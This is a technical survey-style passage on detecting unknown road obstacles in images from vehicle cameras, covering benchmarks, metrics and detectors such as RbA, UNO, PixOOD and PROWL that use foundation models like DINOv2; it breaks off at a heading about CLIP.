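# Vision foundation models and open-vocabulary methods on road anomaly benchmarks

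## The task, the benchmarks and the pretrained models

Road anomaly segmentation means marking, in an image from a vehicle's camera, every pixel of any object that the driving classes do not cover, such as a cow, a lost tyre or a cardboard box. It grew out of work on automated driving, where a car has to avoid obstacles even if they belong to none of those classes. The terms "out-of-distribution segmentation" and "outlier segmentation" mean much the same thing. Since 2023, many methods have started from foundation models, which are networks pretrained on very large, broad datasets and reused for many purposes.

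### Known classes and wrong labels

Ordinary semantic segmentation assigns each pixel of an image to one class from a fixed list. For street scenes, the usual list comes from Cityscapes, a dataset of European city streets with 2,975 training images. The list has 19 classes. Eight cover people and vehicles (person, rider, bicycle, motorcycle, car, bus, truck and train), and the other eleven cover the surroundings (sky, vegetation, terrain, road, sidewalk, building, fence, wall, pole, traffic sign and traffic light). An anomaly is an object that belongs to none of these known classes.

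A network limited to this list cannot label a pixel "none of these". For each pixel, its last layer produces 19 scores, which the softmax function turns into positive shares that add up to 1, however strange the object is. The class with the largest share becomes the label. The network therefore labels a cow as a person, a car or a patchwork of several classes. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) shows a tiger that a leading network of the time labelled "person" with high confidence.

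The high confidence is the harder part of the problem. If networks were reliably unsure about unknown objects, it would be enough to flag every pixel whose largest share is low. Researchers use this rule, called maximum softmax, as a baseline. It performs badly, partly because networks can be confident about unknown objects, as with the tiger, and partly because they are also unsure about ordinary pixels, especially those on the border between two known classes.

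### The test sets

*Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) lists five widely used benchmarks: LostAndFound, Fishyscapes, RoadAnomaly, SegmentMeIfYouCan and StreetHazards. Most of the results on foundation models come from the first four. StreetHazards relies on synthetic anomalies.

LostAndFound is the oldest of the benchmarks. For *Lost and Found* (2016), Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues placed 37 types of obstacle in 13 street settings and annotated 2,104 video frames, marking only the obstacles and the free road. Blum and colleagues turned part of it into Fishyscapes Lost and Found, with 100 validation and 275 test images. They dropped the sequences in which the obstacle was a child or a bicycle, since Cityscapes covers both, and labelled the rest of the scene so that the whole image could be used for evaluation. The camera setup matches that of Cityscapes, and most of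 the objects are very small.

RoadAnomaly consists of 60 images that Lis, Nakka and colleagues collected online for *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis* (2019). The images show animals, rocks, lost tyres, trash cans and construction equipment on or near roads. *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes* (2021) leaves the set out of its main experiments on the grounds that 60 images cannot establish how well a method generalises.

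Most papers now report results on SegmentMeIfYouCan, a benchmark by Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021). Its test labels are private, so researchers submit predictions to a server. The Anomaly Track has 100 test images, each of a different scene, with 26 types of anomaly that cover 0.5% to 40% of the image. The Obstacle Track has 327 test images, including some of snowy roads and some taken at night, with 31 types of obstacle, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. A further 85 images show night and extreme weather. Chan and colleagues excluded these from their experiments, but some later papers include them and report 412 images for the track. The benchmark also evaluates predictions on LostAndFound-NoKnown, a cleaned version of the LostAndFound test set with 1,043 images and seven types of object.

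These sets differ in their region of interest, the part of the image that is scored. On the Anomaly Track and Fishyscapes, this is the whole image except "void" pixels, which the annotators could not label or did not care about, such as mountains in the background. On the Obstacle Track and LostAndFound-NoKnown, it is the road surface and whatever stands on it. False alarms on shop fronts therefore lower a detector's score on the Anomaly Track but don't affect it on the Obstacle Track. Lis and colleagues had already found that methods score higher when only the road is evaluated.

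### The three scores

A detector gives each pixel an anomaly score, and a threshold turns that score into a label of anomalous or not. Two of the usual metrics measure pixel-level performance.

Average precision (AP) summarizes performance across all thresholds. At each threshold, precision is the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous, and recall is the share of anomalous pixels that the detector flags. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and higher is better. FPR95 is the share of normal pixels flagged at the threshold where the detector catches 95% of the anomalous pixels, and lower is better.

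The third measure, mean F1, counts objects. The benchmark groups neighbouring flagged pixels into regions and compares them with the true objects. A true object counts as found if the overlap exceeds a threshold, and a predicted region counts as a false alarm if too little of it lies on any true object. With TP objects found, FN objects missed and FP false alarms,

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FN + FP).

Chan and colleagues average this over overlap thresholds from 0.25 to 0.75. Papers usually give the result on a scale from 0 to 100.

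In an invented image with a million scored pixels, 9,600 belong to a cow and 400 to a bottle. A detector gives its highest scores to 9,000 of the cow's pixels, followed by 9,900 pixels of harmless wet road, the other 600 cow pixels, and then everything else, with the bottle last. To catch 95% of the anomaly pixels (9,500), the threshold has to drop below the wet road's scores. That flags 9,900 of the 990,000 normal pixels, so FPR95 is 1%. AP is about 93%. Both figures look excellent even though the detector has missed the bottle completely. For mean F1, the benchmark's default method picks the threshold with the best balance of pixel precision and recall, which here flags only the first 9,000 cow pixels. With one object found, one missed and no false alarms, the score is 2/(2+1+0), or 67 out of 100.

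Large objects dominate the pixel measures in this way on real test sets too. What a low FPR95 means also depends on the size of the anomalies. On the Obstacle Track, obstacles make up 0.12% of all pixels and normal road makes up 39%, so a false positive rate of 1% means about three falsely flagged pixels for every obstacle pixel.

### The detectors that foundation models had to beat

By 2023 the strongest detectors no longer evaluated pixels one at a time. Most of them build on Mask2Former, a general-purpose segmentation network introduced by Cheng, Misra and colleagues (2021). Its backbone turns the image into features, its pixel decoder upsamples these to high resolution, and its transformer decoder refines a set of learned vectors called object queries, 100 of them by default. Each query produces a mask, which gives every pixel a score for how strongly it belongs to one region, and a set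 of class probabilities for that region as a whole. These include the probability of "no object", for queries that match nothing in the image.

Classifying whole regions suits anomaly detection because the detector tends to flag an entire object instead of scattered pixels. Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues (2022) found a second advantage in *RbA*. After training, most queries specialise in a single class. When the researchers switched off every query except the specialist for a given class, accuracy hardly changed for most classes and fell only for rare ones such as train, truck and bus. The network thus behaves like a set of separate yes-or-no detectors, all of which can reject the same region.

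RbA, short for "rejected by all", turns this into a score. For a pixel x and a known class k, let L_k(x) be the sum over all queries of the query's probability for class k times its mask value at x. Then

RbA(x) = −[tanh L₁(x) + tanh L₂(x) + … + tanh L₁₉(x)],

where tanh squeezes each term to below 1. Some invented values show what the sum is for. A clear road pixel might have L = 0.97 for road and almost nothing elsewhere, which gives −0.75. A pixel on the kerb might have 0.45 for road and 0.45 for sidewalk. A rule based on the largest value alone would find this pixel suspicious, but RbA adds the two terms and arrives at −0.84, safely normal. A pixel on a cow, with next to nothing for any class, scores close to 0 and stands out as the anomaly.

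The other main component is outlier exposure, which trains the detector on images of objects outside the known classes. Nayal and colleagues took 300 images from COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs with outlined objects, and pasted objects from them into Cityscapes scenes. They adjusted only 0.21% of the network's parameters so that the pasted pixels got high RbA scores. On RoadAnomaly, AP rose from 78.5 to 85.4 and FPR95 fell from 11.8 to 6.9.

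Delić, Grcić and Šegvić (2024) introduced UNO in *Outlier detection by ensembling uncertainty with negative objectness*. They gave Mask2Former an extra class for the pasted objects, separate from "no object". UNO's score for a region is the probability of this outlier class minus the highest probability of any known class. An object can therefore score high because it resembles the training outliers or because it resembles none of the known classes. With real outliers in training, the combined score reached an AP of 88.5 on RoadAnomaly, compared with 80.4 for the outlier class alone and 66.2 for the known-class part alone.

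Two more detectors belong to this family. Grcić, Šarić and Šegvić, in *On Advantages of Mask-level Recognition for Outlier-aware Segmentation*, proposed EAM, which computes an uncertainty for each mask and spreads it over the mask's pixels. Rai, Cermelli and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation*, built Mask2Anomaly, which changes the attention mechanism so that queries also draw on the background, where the original Mask2Former can lose an anomaly altogether. The papers report these scores on SegmentMeIfYouCan:

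| Method | Outliers in training | Anomaly Track, AP / FPR95 | Obstacle Track, AP / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | none | 28.0 / 72.0 | 15.7 / 16.6 |
| RbA | none | 86.1 / 15.9 | 87.8 / 3.3 |
| RbA | COCO objects | 90.9 / 11.6 | 91.8 / 0.5 |
| EAM | none | 76.3 / 93.9 | 66.9 / 17.9 |
| EAM | ADE20K objects | 93.8 / 4.1 | 92.9 / 0.5 |
| Mask2Anomaly | pasted objects | 88.7 / 14.6 | 93.3 / 0.2 |
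| UNO | synthetic patches | 96.1 / 2.3 | 89.0 / 0.6 |
| UNO | ADE20K objects | 96.3 / 2.0 | 93.2 / 0.2 |

(ADE20K is another general dataset with outlined objects. The synthetic patches come from a generative model that Delić and colleagues trained alongside the detector.)

The table overstates the effect of outlier exposure on EAM, because the version with outliers was also trained on Mapillary Vistas, a second and more varied street dataset. Small differences between papers also deserve little weight, since reported scores for the same method can differ. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) lists RbA with an AP of 95.1 on the Obstacle Track, while the original RbA paper reports 91.8.

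Still, UNO was already within four points of the maximum AP on the Anomaly Track. There was more room for improvement on small objects. On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, UNO's AP was 74.8 with real outliers and 56.4 without them, and its FPR95 without them was 55.1. In the survey by Shoeb and colleagues, RbA with outliers reached an AP of 79.3 and an FPR95 of 22.6 on LostAndFound-NoKnown.

Researchers who use outlier exposure acknowledge a weakness in it. Delić and colleagues write that it biases a detector towards test objects that look like the training outliers, and Grcić and colleagues warn of over-optimistic results where the two overlap. For example, COCO includes cows, sheep and horses, and animals are among the standard anomalies in the test sets, so a detector trained on pasted cows is not detecting an unknown object when it finds a cow. Controlled comparisons give some evidence on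 whether outlier exposure still helps when the backbone is a foundation model.

These detectors also used pretraining. Cheng and colleagues initialized their largest backbone, Swin-L, with weights pretrained on ImageNet-22K, a labelled collection with roughly 22,000 categories, and both EAM and UNO use Swin-L. Mask2Anomaly uses a frozen backbone with weights from self-supervised training on the smaller ImageNet. The choice of backbone already made a large difference. With the RbA score and no outliers, Nayal and colleagues got an AP of 38.1 on RoadAnomaly from an older convolutional backbone, ResNet-101, and 78.5 from Swin-B. Pretraining was therefore in use before foundation models, which changed its scale and breadth, and often its method.

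### CLIP, DINOv2 and Segment Anything

Three foundation models account for most of the entries. They differ in what they were trained on and what they output, and these differences determine how each can be used to detect anomalies.

OpenAI released CLIP in 2021, after training it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a vector. Training uses large batches of pairs. It raises the similarity between each image and its own text and lowers the similarity between that image and the other texts in the batch. Afterwards a user can compare an image with any set of phrases, such as "a photo of a cow", and take the closest one as the label. Open-vocabulary models use this ability to assign labels supplied as text at test time. CLIP's training matches whole images with whole captions and doesn't specify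 which pixels a word refers to, so methods that need a label for every pixel have to add a way to link words to pixels.

Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained DINOv2 on 142 million images without text, arguing in part that captions only approximate what an image contains and may lose pixel-level detail. The training uses two copies of a network, a student and a teacher, which receive different crops of the same image. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's output. It also learns to match the teacher's output for patches of the image that are hidden from the student. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's earlier weights, so training needs no human labels. The finished model returns one vector for the image and one for each small patch. The patch vectors make it attractive for segmentation, and Oquab and colleagues designed them to work as frozen features,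 so a user can leave the backbone's weights unchanged and train only a small part on top.

DINOv2 was trained without category names, but human choices still shaped its data. The researchers started with 1.2 billion unique images from the web and retrieved those that resembled images in existing curated datasets, such as ImageNet-22K. For large curated datasets, they typically took the four nearest neighbours of each image. The training images therefore lean towards things people had already chosen to collect.

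Segment Anything, which Meta released in 2023, takes an image and a prompt, such as a point or a box, and outputs one or more masks for whatever is at that location. Meta trained it on 11 million photographs with 1.1 billion masks, nearly all of which the model itself generated in the last stage of data collection. The masks have no class names. Segment Anything can outline a cardboard box without a class for it, but it outlines a car or a manhole cover just as readily, so another method is needed to identify which masks are anomalies.

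### Two senses of "unknown"

Chan and colleagues define an anomaly as an object that fits none of the Cityscapes class definitions. They recommend a network trained on Cityscapes but let participants choose their own network and training data. As long as participants trained mainly on Cityscapes, the definition roughly matched what their networks had not learned. The rules also allow a backbone pretrained on a hundred million web images, but the definition no longer matches what such a backbone has not learned.

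An object can be unknown because none of the 19 known classes covers it, or because the pretraining data contained hardly anything like it. A cow is outside the 19 classes, but photographs of cows are common on the web, which is also where the images of RoadAnomaly and the Anomaly Track came from. A crushed piece of machinery that has fallen off a lorry may be unknown in both senses. Detecting the cow shows that a pretrained model can pick out things that the driving labels leave out, which is useful because a car should brake for cows, but it is much weaker evidence that the model would detect the machinery.

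The benchmark scores do not show whether broad pretraining solves the unknown-object problem or only changes which objects are unknown, from those that the driving labels omit to those that rarely appear on the web.

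## Benchmark tests of frozen image features without anomaly training data

A detector can work without examples of anomalies if it has a good description of what is normal. It records what road, cars and buildings look like in a network's features and flags every pixel whose features lie far from that record. In *PixOOD*, Vojíř, Šochman and Matas (2024) prefer this approach on principle, arguing that pasting COCO objects into training scenes assumes something about what anomalies look like, which contradicts the meaning of "anomaly".

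The approach depends on how well its features separate a cow, for example, from every kind of normal pixel when the detector was given no examples of cows. Frozen features from a foundation model are an obvious candidate because the model was trained on far more than street scenes.

### Nearest neighbours on street scenes

Galesso, Argus and Brox (2022) introduced the forerunner of these methods in *Far Away in the Deep Space*, without using a foundation model. They took a technique from factory inspection that detects a defect when a product looks unlike any stored example. Factory products are nearly identical, but street scenes vary much more, and an earlier attempt to use the technique on them had done worse than most baselines.

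cDNP ("combined deep neighbour proximity") starts from an ordinary segmentation network trained on Cityscapes and stores 100,000 feature vectors from the training images. For each patch of a test image, it finds the three stored vectors closest to the patch's vector and averages their distances. A large average means that the training images contained nothing similar. The method then adds a second score based on the network's uncertainty about its predicted label.

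On RoadAnomaly, cDNP reached an AP of 85.6 and an FPR95 of 9.8, while RbA without outliers reached 78.5 and 11.8. cDNP's AP was 88.9 on the Anomaly Track but 72.7 on the Obstacle Track, where the objects are smaller. Galesso and colleagues attribute its weaker results on small objects to the features' low resolution, since each vector describes a whole patch of the image.

The choice of features mattered more than the distance rule. With distances alone, ResNet-50, a convolutional network, reached an AP of 27.8 on RoadAnomaly, while a small vision transformer reached 79.5. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and combines information across them through several parallel "heads", each of which produces its own part of the feature vector. Training the transformer with one head instead of six lowered its AP from 80 to 45. Splitting a convolutional network's features into three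 groups raised its AP from 31 to 44. Distances tend to become uninformative in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and dividing the features into groups seems to reduce that problem.

The network that produced these features had already learned the Cityscapes classes, so they were not frozen foundation features. In an appendix, Galesso and colleagues came closer to testing such features by applying the same distance rule to a frozen transformer trained without labels by DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. AP on RoadAnomaly was 67.8, compared with about 85 for a transformer of the same size after segmentation training. Features learned without driving labels therefore separated many anomalies from normal pixels, but training on the driving classes improved them considerably.

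*Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Detection on Road Scenes and Beyond* (Galesso, Schröppel and colleagues, 2024) introduced DOoD, a successor that replaces the stored vectors with a small generative model. The researchers add random noise to normal feature vectors and train the model to estimate that noise. At test time, DOoD adds noise to each vector of the new image. If the vector is unlike the normal ones, the model's estimate points in the wrong direction, and the size of that error is the anomaly score. The model handles one vector at a time, because neighbouring vectors would help it guess an anomaly's features from their surroundings. DOoD, too, takes its features from a network trained on the driving classes.

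### How PixOOD scores a pixel

PixOOD keeps a large version of the foundation model DINOv2 frozen and trains only small components on Cityscapes. Vojíř and colleagues presented the method at a conference in 2024. The 2026 journal version adds a second scoring method and more results. The results below come from the journal version.

DINOv2 first divides the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and computes a feature vector of 1,024 numbers for each patch. A small two-layer classifier then gives each patch a score for each of the 19 known classes.

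The second step builds a compact record of each class. A single average vector would be a poor summary, since a patch on a car's wheel looks nothing like one on its windscreen. PixOOD therefore places up to 1,000 representative points per class among the feature vectors of that class. It finds them by minimising

L = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ wᵢₖ · [d(xᵢ, cₖ)/βₖ + log βₖ],

where xᵢ is the vector of training patch i, cₖ is a representative, d is the distance between them and βₖ is a learned radius for that representative. The weight wᵢₖ is largest for the representatives nearest to the patch. Early in training the weights spread each patch over several representatives, and later they concentrate on the nearest one.

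This is a variation on K-means, the standard method for grouping points around centres. K-means squares the distances, so a few isolated patches can pull the centres towards them. PixOOD leaves the distances unsquared to avoid this. The log βₖ term stops the radii from growing without limit. Training also moves any representative with too few patches to the position of a randomly chosen patch, so that each one represents a similar number of patches. The representatives are then closer together where normal patches are common, and the distance to the nearest one indicates how unusual a new patch is.

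The third step reduces each patch to two numbers per class: the classifier's score for the class and the distance to the nearest representative of the class. The researchers fit a bell-shaped distribution to these pairs for normal patches of each class. They have no examples of unknown objects, so for those they assume a very wide bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. The reduction to two dimensions makes this simple assumption possible, since it would be very hard to say anything sensible about where unknown objects might lie in 1,024 dimensions.

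The decision between the two follows a rule from classical statistics, named after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. The user sets a limit ε on the share of normal patches that the detector may wrongly flag. Among all rules that respect this limit, the best one lets the fewest unknown patches through as normal. Neyman and Pearson's result is that the best rule compares a likelihood ratio with a threshold μ:

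r(z) = p(z | normal) / p(z | unknown).

The detector accepts a patch as normal if r(z) is above μ and flags it otherwise. The threshold μ is the highest value that keeps false alarms within ε.

Benchmarks need a score rather than a yes-or-no decision, so PixOOD adds a calibration step. For each value of the ratio, it calculates the share of normal patches with a ratio at or below that value. The anomaly score is 1 minus that share. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch as anomalous when it doesn't plausibly fit any known class.

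In an example with invented numbers, normal road patches have classifier scores for road of around 12, give or take 2, and distances of around 20, give or take 3. A pixel on a cardboard box in the road has a score of 7 and a distance of 29. For these two values, the density of normal road is 0.000013 and the density of the wide distribution for unknown objects is 0.000075, so the ratio is about 0.17. Only 0.05% of normal road patches have a ratio that low, so the anomaly score is 1 − 0.0005, or 0.9995.

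A pixel of wet asphalt beside the box has a classifier score of 10 and a distance of 23. Its ratio is about 120, and 37% of normal road patches have a lower ratio, so its anomaly score is 0.63. A threshold low enough to flag this pixel would also flag 37% of normal road patches. A threshold of 0.95 flags the box but not the asphalt, with false alarms on 5% of normal road patches.

So far the example compares each pixel with road alone. PixOOD has several ways of combining the classes, and they lead to very different results:

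- The road-class variant uses road and sidewalk and takes the lower of the two anomaly scores. A pixel on the kerb might score 0.99 against road but 0.40 against sidewalk, and it then counts as normal.
- The per-class variant picks the class with the highest classifier score and uses the anomaly score for that class.
- The unified variant, new in the journal version, has one two-dimensional space for all classes. Its two numbers are the highest classifier score for any class and the distance to the nearest representative of any class.

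Vojíř and colleagues tested the components on road pixels from RoadAnomaly, Fishyscapes Lost and Found, and the obstacle images in SegmentMeIfYouCan. The mean AP was 73.9 with the classifier alone, using maximum softmax, 81.1 with the distance alone, and 94.8 with the full method, so the classifier and the distance evidently make different mistakes. Replacing the 1,000 representatives with a single average per class lowered the mean AP to 88.1, while 200 representatives were almost as good as 1,000.

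PixOOD enlarges the grid of DINOv2 features sevenfold before it computes the scores, which raised the mean AP from 92.1 to 94.8. The enlargement also increases the processing time for an image of about 2,000 by 1,000 pixels from 1.2 to 4.7 seconds. De Martino and colleagues address this slowdown in their real-time version.

### Results on SegmentMeIfYouCan

The table compares PixOOD with other detectors that use no real outliers in training.

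| Method | Anomaly Track, AP / FPR95 / mean F1 | Obstacle Track, AP / FPR95 / mean F1 |
|---|---|---|
| PixOOD, road and sidewalk | not reported | 88.9 / 0.3 / 50.8 |
| PixOOD, per class | 73.0 / 53.4 / 25.9 | 74.7 / 1.0 / 35.7 |
| PixOOD, unified | 86.0 / 25.0 / 35.1 | 82.6 / 0.5 / 41.9 |
| cDNP | 88.9 / 11.4 / 28.1 | 72.7 / 1.4 / not reported |
| RbA | 86.1 / 15.9 / 42.0 | 87.8 / 3.3 / 50.4 |
| UNO, synthetic patches | 96.1 / 2.3 / 58.9 | 89.0 / 0.6 / 76.3 |

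On the Obstacle Track, the road-class variant has almost the same AP as UNO and half its FPR95. This is a strong result for a method that trains without outliers, since even this version of UNO trains on synthetic ones. Given the track's ratio of road to obstacle pixels, an FPR95 of 0.3 still means about one falsely flagged pixel for every obstacle pixel.

PixOOD compares less favourably on mean F1, scoring 50.8 to UNO's 76.3. It judges each patch separately, without grouping patches into objects, so it may mark only part of a box, leave a hole in the middle or add scattered fragments around it. These errors lower AP only slightly but greatly reduce mean F1, which counts objects. UNO classifies whole regions and avoids most of these errors. A partial detection may still be enough for a car to decide whether something is in its way, but scattered false alarms are a nuisance.

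On LostAndFound-NoKnown, the road-class variant reached an AP of 85.1. NFlowJS, a detector trained on synthetic outliers, did better there with 89.3.

PixOOD falls behind on the Anomaly Track. Its per-class variant reached 73.0 and its unified variant 86.0, ten points below UNO. Both variants also trail cDNP, whose backbone was pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on the Cityscapes classes. The much broader pretraining of PixOOD's frozen backbone did not make up for the lack of tuning on street scenes, at least with PixOOD's scoring method.

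### Mountains, open-roofed cars and incomplete masks

Vojíř and colleagues attribute PixOOD's weak Anomaly Track results to typical errors, including finding an object but marking only part of it. PixOOD also flags mountains and forests as anomalies, because its record of normal patches comes from the European cities in Cityscapes, while the Anomaly Track has images from many parts of the world. Where the annotators labelled a mountain as void, flagging it does not affect the score, but a car using PixOOD would still get the false alarm.

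The third typical error is flagging known classes that look unfamiliar. For example, PixOOD flags the open roof of a convertible. It represents cars only by 1,000 points that describe those in Cityscapes, and the view through an open roof is far from every one of these points.

The researchers do not see this as entirely a fault, because their method detects departures from the training data and users of some applications would want to know about an unusual car. They also call the benchmark's definition of an anomaly vague. This criticism is fair for scenery, since Cityscapes has no class for mountains and the benchmark does not count them as anomalies either. It is less convincing for the convertible, because the benchmark defines anomalies by class and a detector that flags ordinary but unfamiliar cars would raise frequent false alarms in a new city.

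The per-class variant is also weak at the border between two known classes. If the classifier picks the wrong class for a patch there, PixOOD compares the patch with the wrong set of representatives, which raises the anomaly score. The unified variant avoids this error because it doesn't pick a class. It also calibrates on all normal patches together, so the classes that fill most of a street scene influence the threshold most. This reduces false alarms over large areas and explains most of the gain from 73.0 to 86.0.

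### How the region of interest changes the verdict

Vojíř and colleagues evaluated the same detectors on RoadAnomaly using the road only and the whole image, so the two settings can be compared directly. None of the detectors in the table was trained on real outliers. DaCUP is a specialised detector that reconstructs the road surface and flags what it cannot reproduce.

| Method | Road only, AP / FPR95 | Whole image, AP / FPR95 |
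|---|---|---|
| PixOOD, road and sidewalk | 96.4 / 4.3 | 42.0 / 55.9 |
| PixOOD, unified | 92.7 / 7.8 | 84.1 / 10.9 |
| DaCUP | 96.2 / 5.5 | 21.2 / 51.4 |
| EAM | 89.0 / 17.9 | 69.4 / 13.4 |
| RbA | 89.8 / 16.5 | 78.7 / 11.8 |
| UNO, synthetic patches | 97.1 / 2.8 | 82.4 / 9.2 |

The road-class variant drops from near the top to near the bottom when the evaluation covers the whole image instead of only the road, even though the detector and images are unchanged. This variant flags pixels that do not look like road or sidewalk. On the road, that is nearly the same as detecting obstacles, but in the whole image it also flags all the houses, trees and sky. On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, where the objects are tiny and the background is large, its score falls from 93.6 to 9.6.

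Restricting evaluation to the road also raises the AP of general detectors, by almost 20 points for EAM and almost 15 for UNO. The methods' scores are closer together on the road than on the whole image. The unified variant of PixOOD leads on the whole image, but UNO leads on the road, with the road-class variant just behind it.

When the whole image is evaluated, the unified variant leads UNO only narrowly on RoadAnomaly, which has 60 images. On the larger Anomaly Track, which also covers the whole image, UNO leads by ten points. RoadAnomaly alone would therefore be misleading about how frozen DINOv2 features compare with a trained detector.

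No PixOOD variant is best for both regions of interest, so users have to decide in advance which part of the scene matters and choose the variant accordingly. Readers of results tables also have to check which region was evaluated. An AP of 96.4 for PixOOD next to 78.7 for RbA would suggest a gap of almost 18 points on RoadAnomaly, but the difference on the road is less than 7 points. Later papers often copy scores from several sources into one table, so a column headed "RoadAnomaly" may mix the two protocols or even different sets of images.

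### PROWL: a few examples per class

PixOOD still trains a classifier and finds its representatives on the full Cityscapes training set. In *Finding Dino*, Sinhamahapatra, Schwaiger and colleagues (2024) wanted to avoid training on street scenes altogether. Their method is PROWL, short for "prototype-based OOD detection without labels". Despite its name, it needs some labels, up to 20 outlined examples of each known class.

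PROWL passes these examples through a small version of DINOv2 and averages the features inside each outline. The result is one vector, or prototype, per example. In a test image, it compares every pixel's features with all the prototypes by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Let v be the highest similarity that a pixel reaches with any prototype. The anomaly score is

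w = 1 − (v − v_min) / (v_max − v_min),

and PROWL flags pixels with w above 0.55. If v_min and v_max are the extremes within the image, as the formula suggests, the least familiar pixel always gets a score of 1, even when the image contains no anomaly. A fixed threshold would then lead to false alarms on empty roads. The test images all contain anomalies, so the benchmark would not reveal this.

In an optional second stage, CutLER, a detector trained on unlabelled ImageNet photographs, outlines prominent foreground objects. PROWL flags an outlined object if most of its pixels are anomalous, and ignores anomalous pixels outside the outlined objects. The researchers also tried STEGO, which groups the features of the entire image into regions and needs unlabelled training images from the new domain.

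| Version of PROWL | RoadAnomaly21, AP / FPR95 | RoadObstacle21, AP / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes only | 46.0 / 26.6 | 11.1 / 47.0 |
| With STEGO regions | 54.0 / 13.5 | 40.2 / 14.1 |
| With CutLER objects | 75.3 / 1.8 | 73.5 / 5.6 |

RoadAnomaly21 and RoadObstacle21 are the datasets for the two tracks of SegmentMeIfYouCan. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues did not submit to the benchmark server, so these scores cover only the images with public labels, 10 for the Anomaly Track and 30 for the Obstacle Track. With so few images, one or two difficult scenes can move a score by several points.

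The paper's comparisons need care for the same reason. Its table sets PROWL's 75.3 beside an AP of 79.8 for cDNP, but cDNP's score comes from a different test, the 60 images of the older RoadAnomaly set. The paper also concludes that PROWL with CutLER outperforms supervised methods without outlier exposure on small obstacles. The only such method with a score in that column is Maskomaly, a detector based on Mask2Former. It had an AP of only 0.96 out of 100 in the paper's own rerun, so beating it is weak evidence for that conclusion. Several supervised detectors on the leaderboard score above 80 on the full Obstacle Track.

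Much of PROWL's success comes from CutLER, a second pretrained model that outlines likely objects. On small obstacles, DINOv2 prototypes alone reached an AP of 11.1, and adding CutLER's outlines raised it to 73.5. The prototypes flag many background pixels that resemble none of the examples, and the outlines remove most of these. But PROWL misses any anomaly that CutLER does not outline, no matter how unusual its features are. The researchers had to set CutLER's detection threshold low to catch small objects, which added noise, and they report failures in dark images.

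PROWL was not very sensitive to the choice of examples. Five per class were enough for a good result, more than 15 brought little improvement, and three different sets of 20 gave similar scores. The list of classes mattered more. In a test on railway scenes, the researchers listed only six known classes and left out vegetation and buildings, and the prototypes alone flagged much of the background as anomalous.

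### Clustering without further training

*Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation with Foundation Models* (Nayal, Salloum and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from the one behind RbA, has the simplest design in this group. It uses InternImage, a large convolutional network. The method is "training-free" in that the team added no training of its own, but the backbone and its decoder had already been fine-tuned on Cityscapes. The paper therefore tests a foundation model adapted to driving rather than purely general features.

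The method works on one image at a time:

1. It takes the features from the third of the backbone's four blocks and sorts them into five clusters with K-means. The researchers chose five because most images contain four or five kinds of thing, which leaves room for something unexpected.
2. For each pixel it takes the decoder's highest raw class score, before softmax. A value below 1.5 counts as uncertain.
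3. It flags a whole cluster as anomalous if more than 30% of the pixels in it are uncertain.

Voting over a whole cluster should cancel out the single uncertain pixels that are common along the borders between classes. On RoadAnomaly, however, the method had an AP of only 50.0 and an FPR95 of 61.6 with the larger version of InternImage, which has 256 million parameters. With the smaller version, which has half as many, the AP was 37.3. In the same table, cDNP has an AP of 85.6 and DOoD 89.1, both without outliers in training. Nayal, Salloum and colleagues acknowledge that their results are not close to the best.

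The researchers suspect that the features of normal and anomalous regions overlap in complex scenes. The small number of clusters probably adds to the problem. An image with road, sky, trees, houses and cars already fills five clusters, so a small anomaly has to share one with something normal. The method then either misses the anomaly or flags everything in the cluster. This fits the researchers' observation that large objects stayed detectable with four, five or six clusters.

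The paper's table also calls for caution. It lists PEBAL, an older detector, as training-free, but the paper's text describes PEBAL as trained on outliers. The new method has a higher AP than PEBAL in the table, while PEBAL has the lower FPR95, at 44.6.

Other researchers have continued with frozen models. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses frozen features and a density estimate on whole camera images to detect unfamiliar conditions as well as unfamiliar objects. *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (Varghese, Hueger and Maag, 2026) computes anomaly scores from Segment Anything 2's confidence about where the road is, and uses estimated depth to discard flat false alarms such as manhole covers.

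### Why the features might separate anomalies

PixOOD's score on the Obstacle Track is good evidence that frozen DINOv2 features separate many anomalies from normal road. The detector was trained without real or synthetic outliers, so the information it uses to detect anomalies must come from the features and the record of normal patches. The DINO experiment by Galesso and colleagues supports the same conclusion with a simpler rule and an older model.

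The reason for the separation is much less clear. DINOv2 may have learned the objects from its web images, or its features may reflect almost any difference in shape and texture, including those of objects it has never seen. The test sets cannot be used to tell which explanation is right, because they do not record how common their objects were in the pretraining images.

PixOOD's score measures distance from Cityscapes, so an object can score high even if it is common in DINOv2's training data. For example, PixOOD mistakenly flags mountains, although photographs of them are plentiful on the web. This property is useful in a detector, because a cow on the road should not count as normal just because DINOv2 was trained on many images of cows. It is unclear whether an object that is rare in both Cityscapes and DINOv2's training data would be equally far from the normal patches, or whether DINOv2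 would give it the features of something ordinary, such as a patch of dirty asphalt.

Comparing the methods with each other does not isolate the effect of the backbone, because they differ in too many other ways. PixOOD and PROWL both use frozen DINOv2, but they differ in model size, in how they represent the known classes, in their rules and in their test images. In their component tests, Vojíř and colleagues varied the representatives, the classifier and the resolution, but not the backbone. The closest to a controlled test in these studies is the appendix on cDNP, which applies one distance rule to several sets of features. In that test, segmentation training on Cityscapes gave the best AP on RoadAnomaly, while iBOT, another model trained without labels, reached only 55.3. The way a backbone was trained can thus change the result by 30 points.

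## Benchmark tests of CLIP and text prompts

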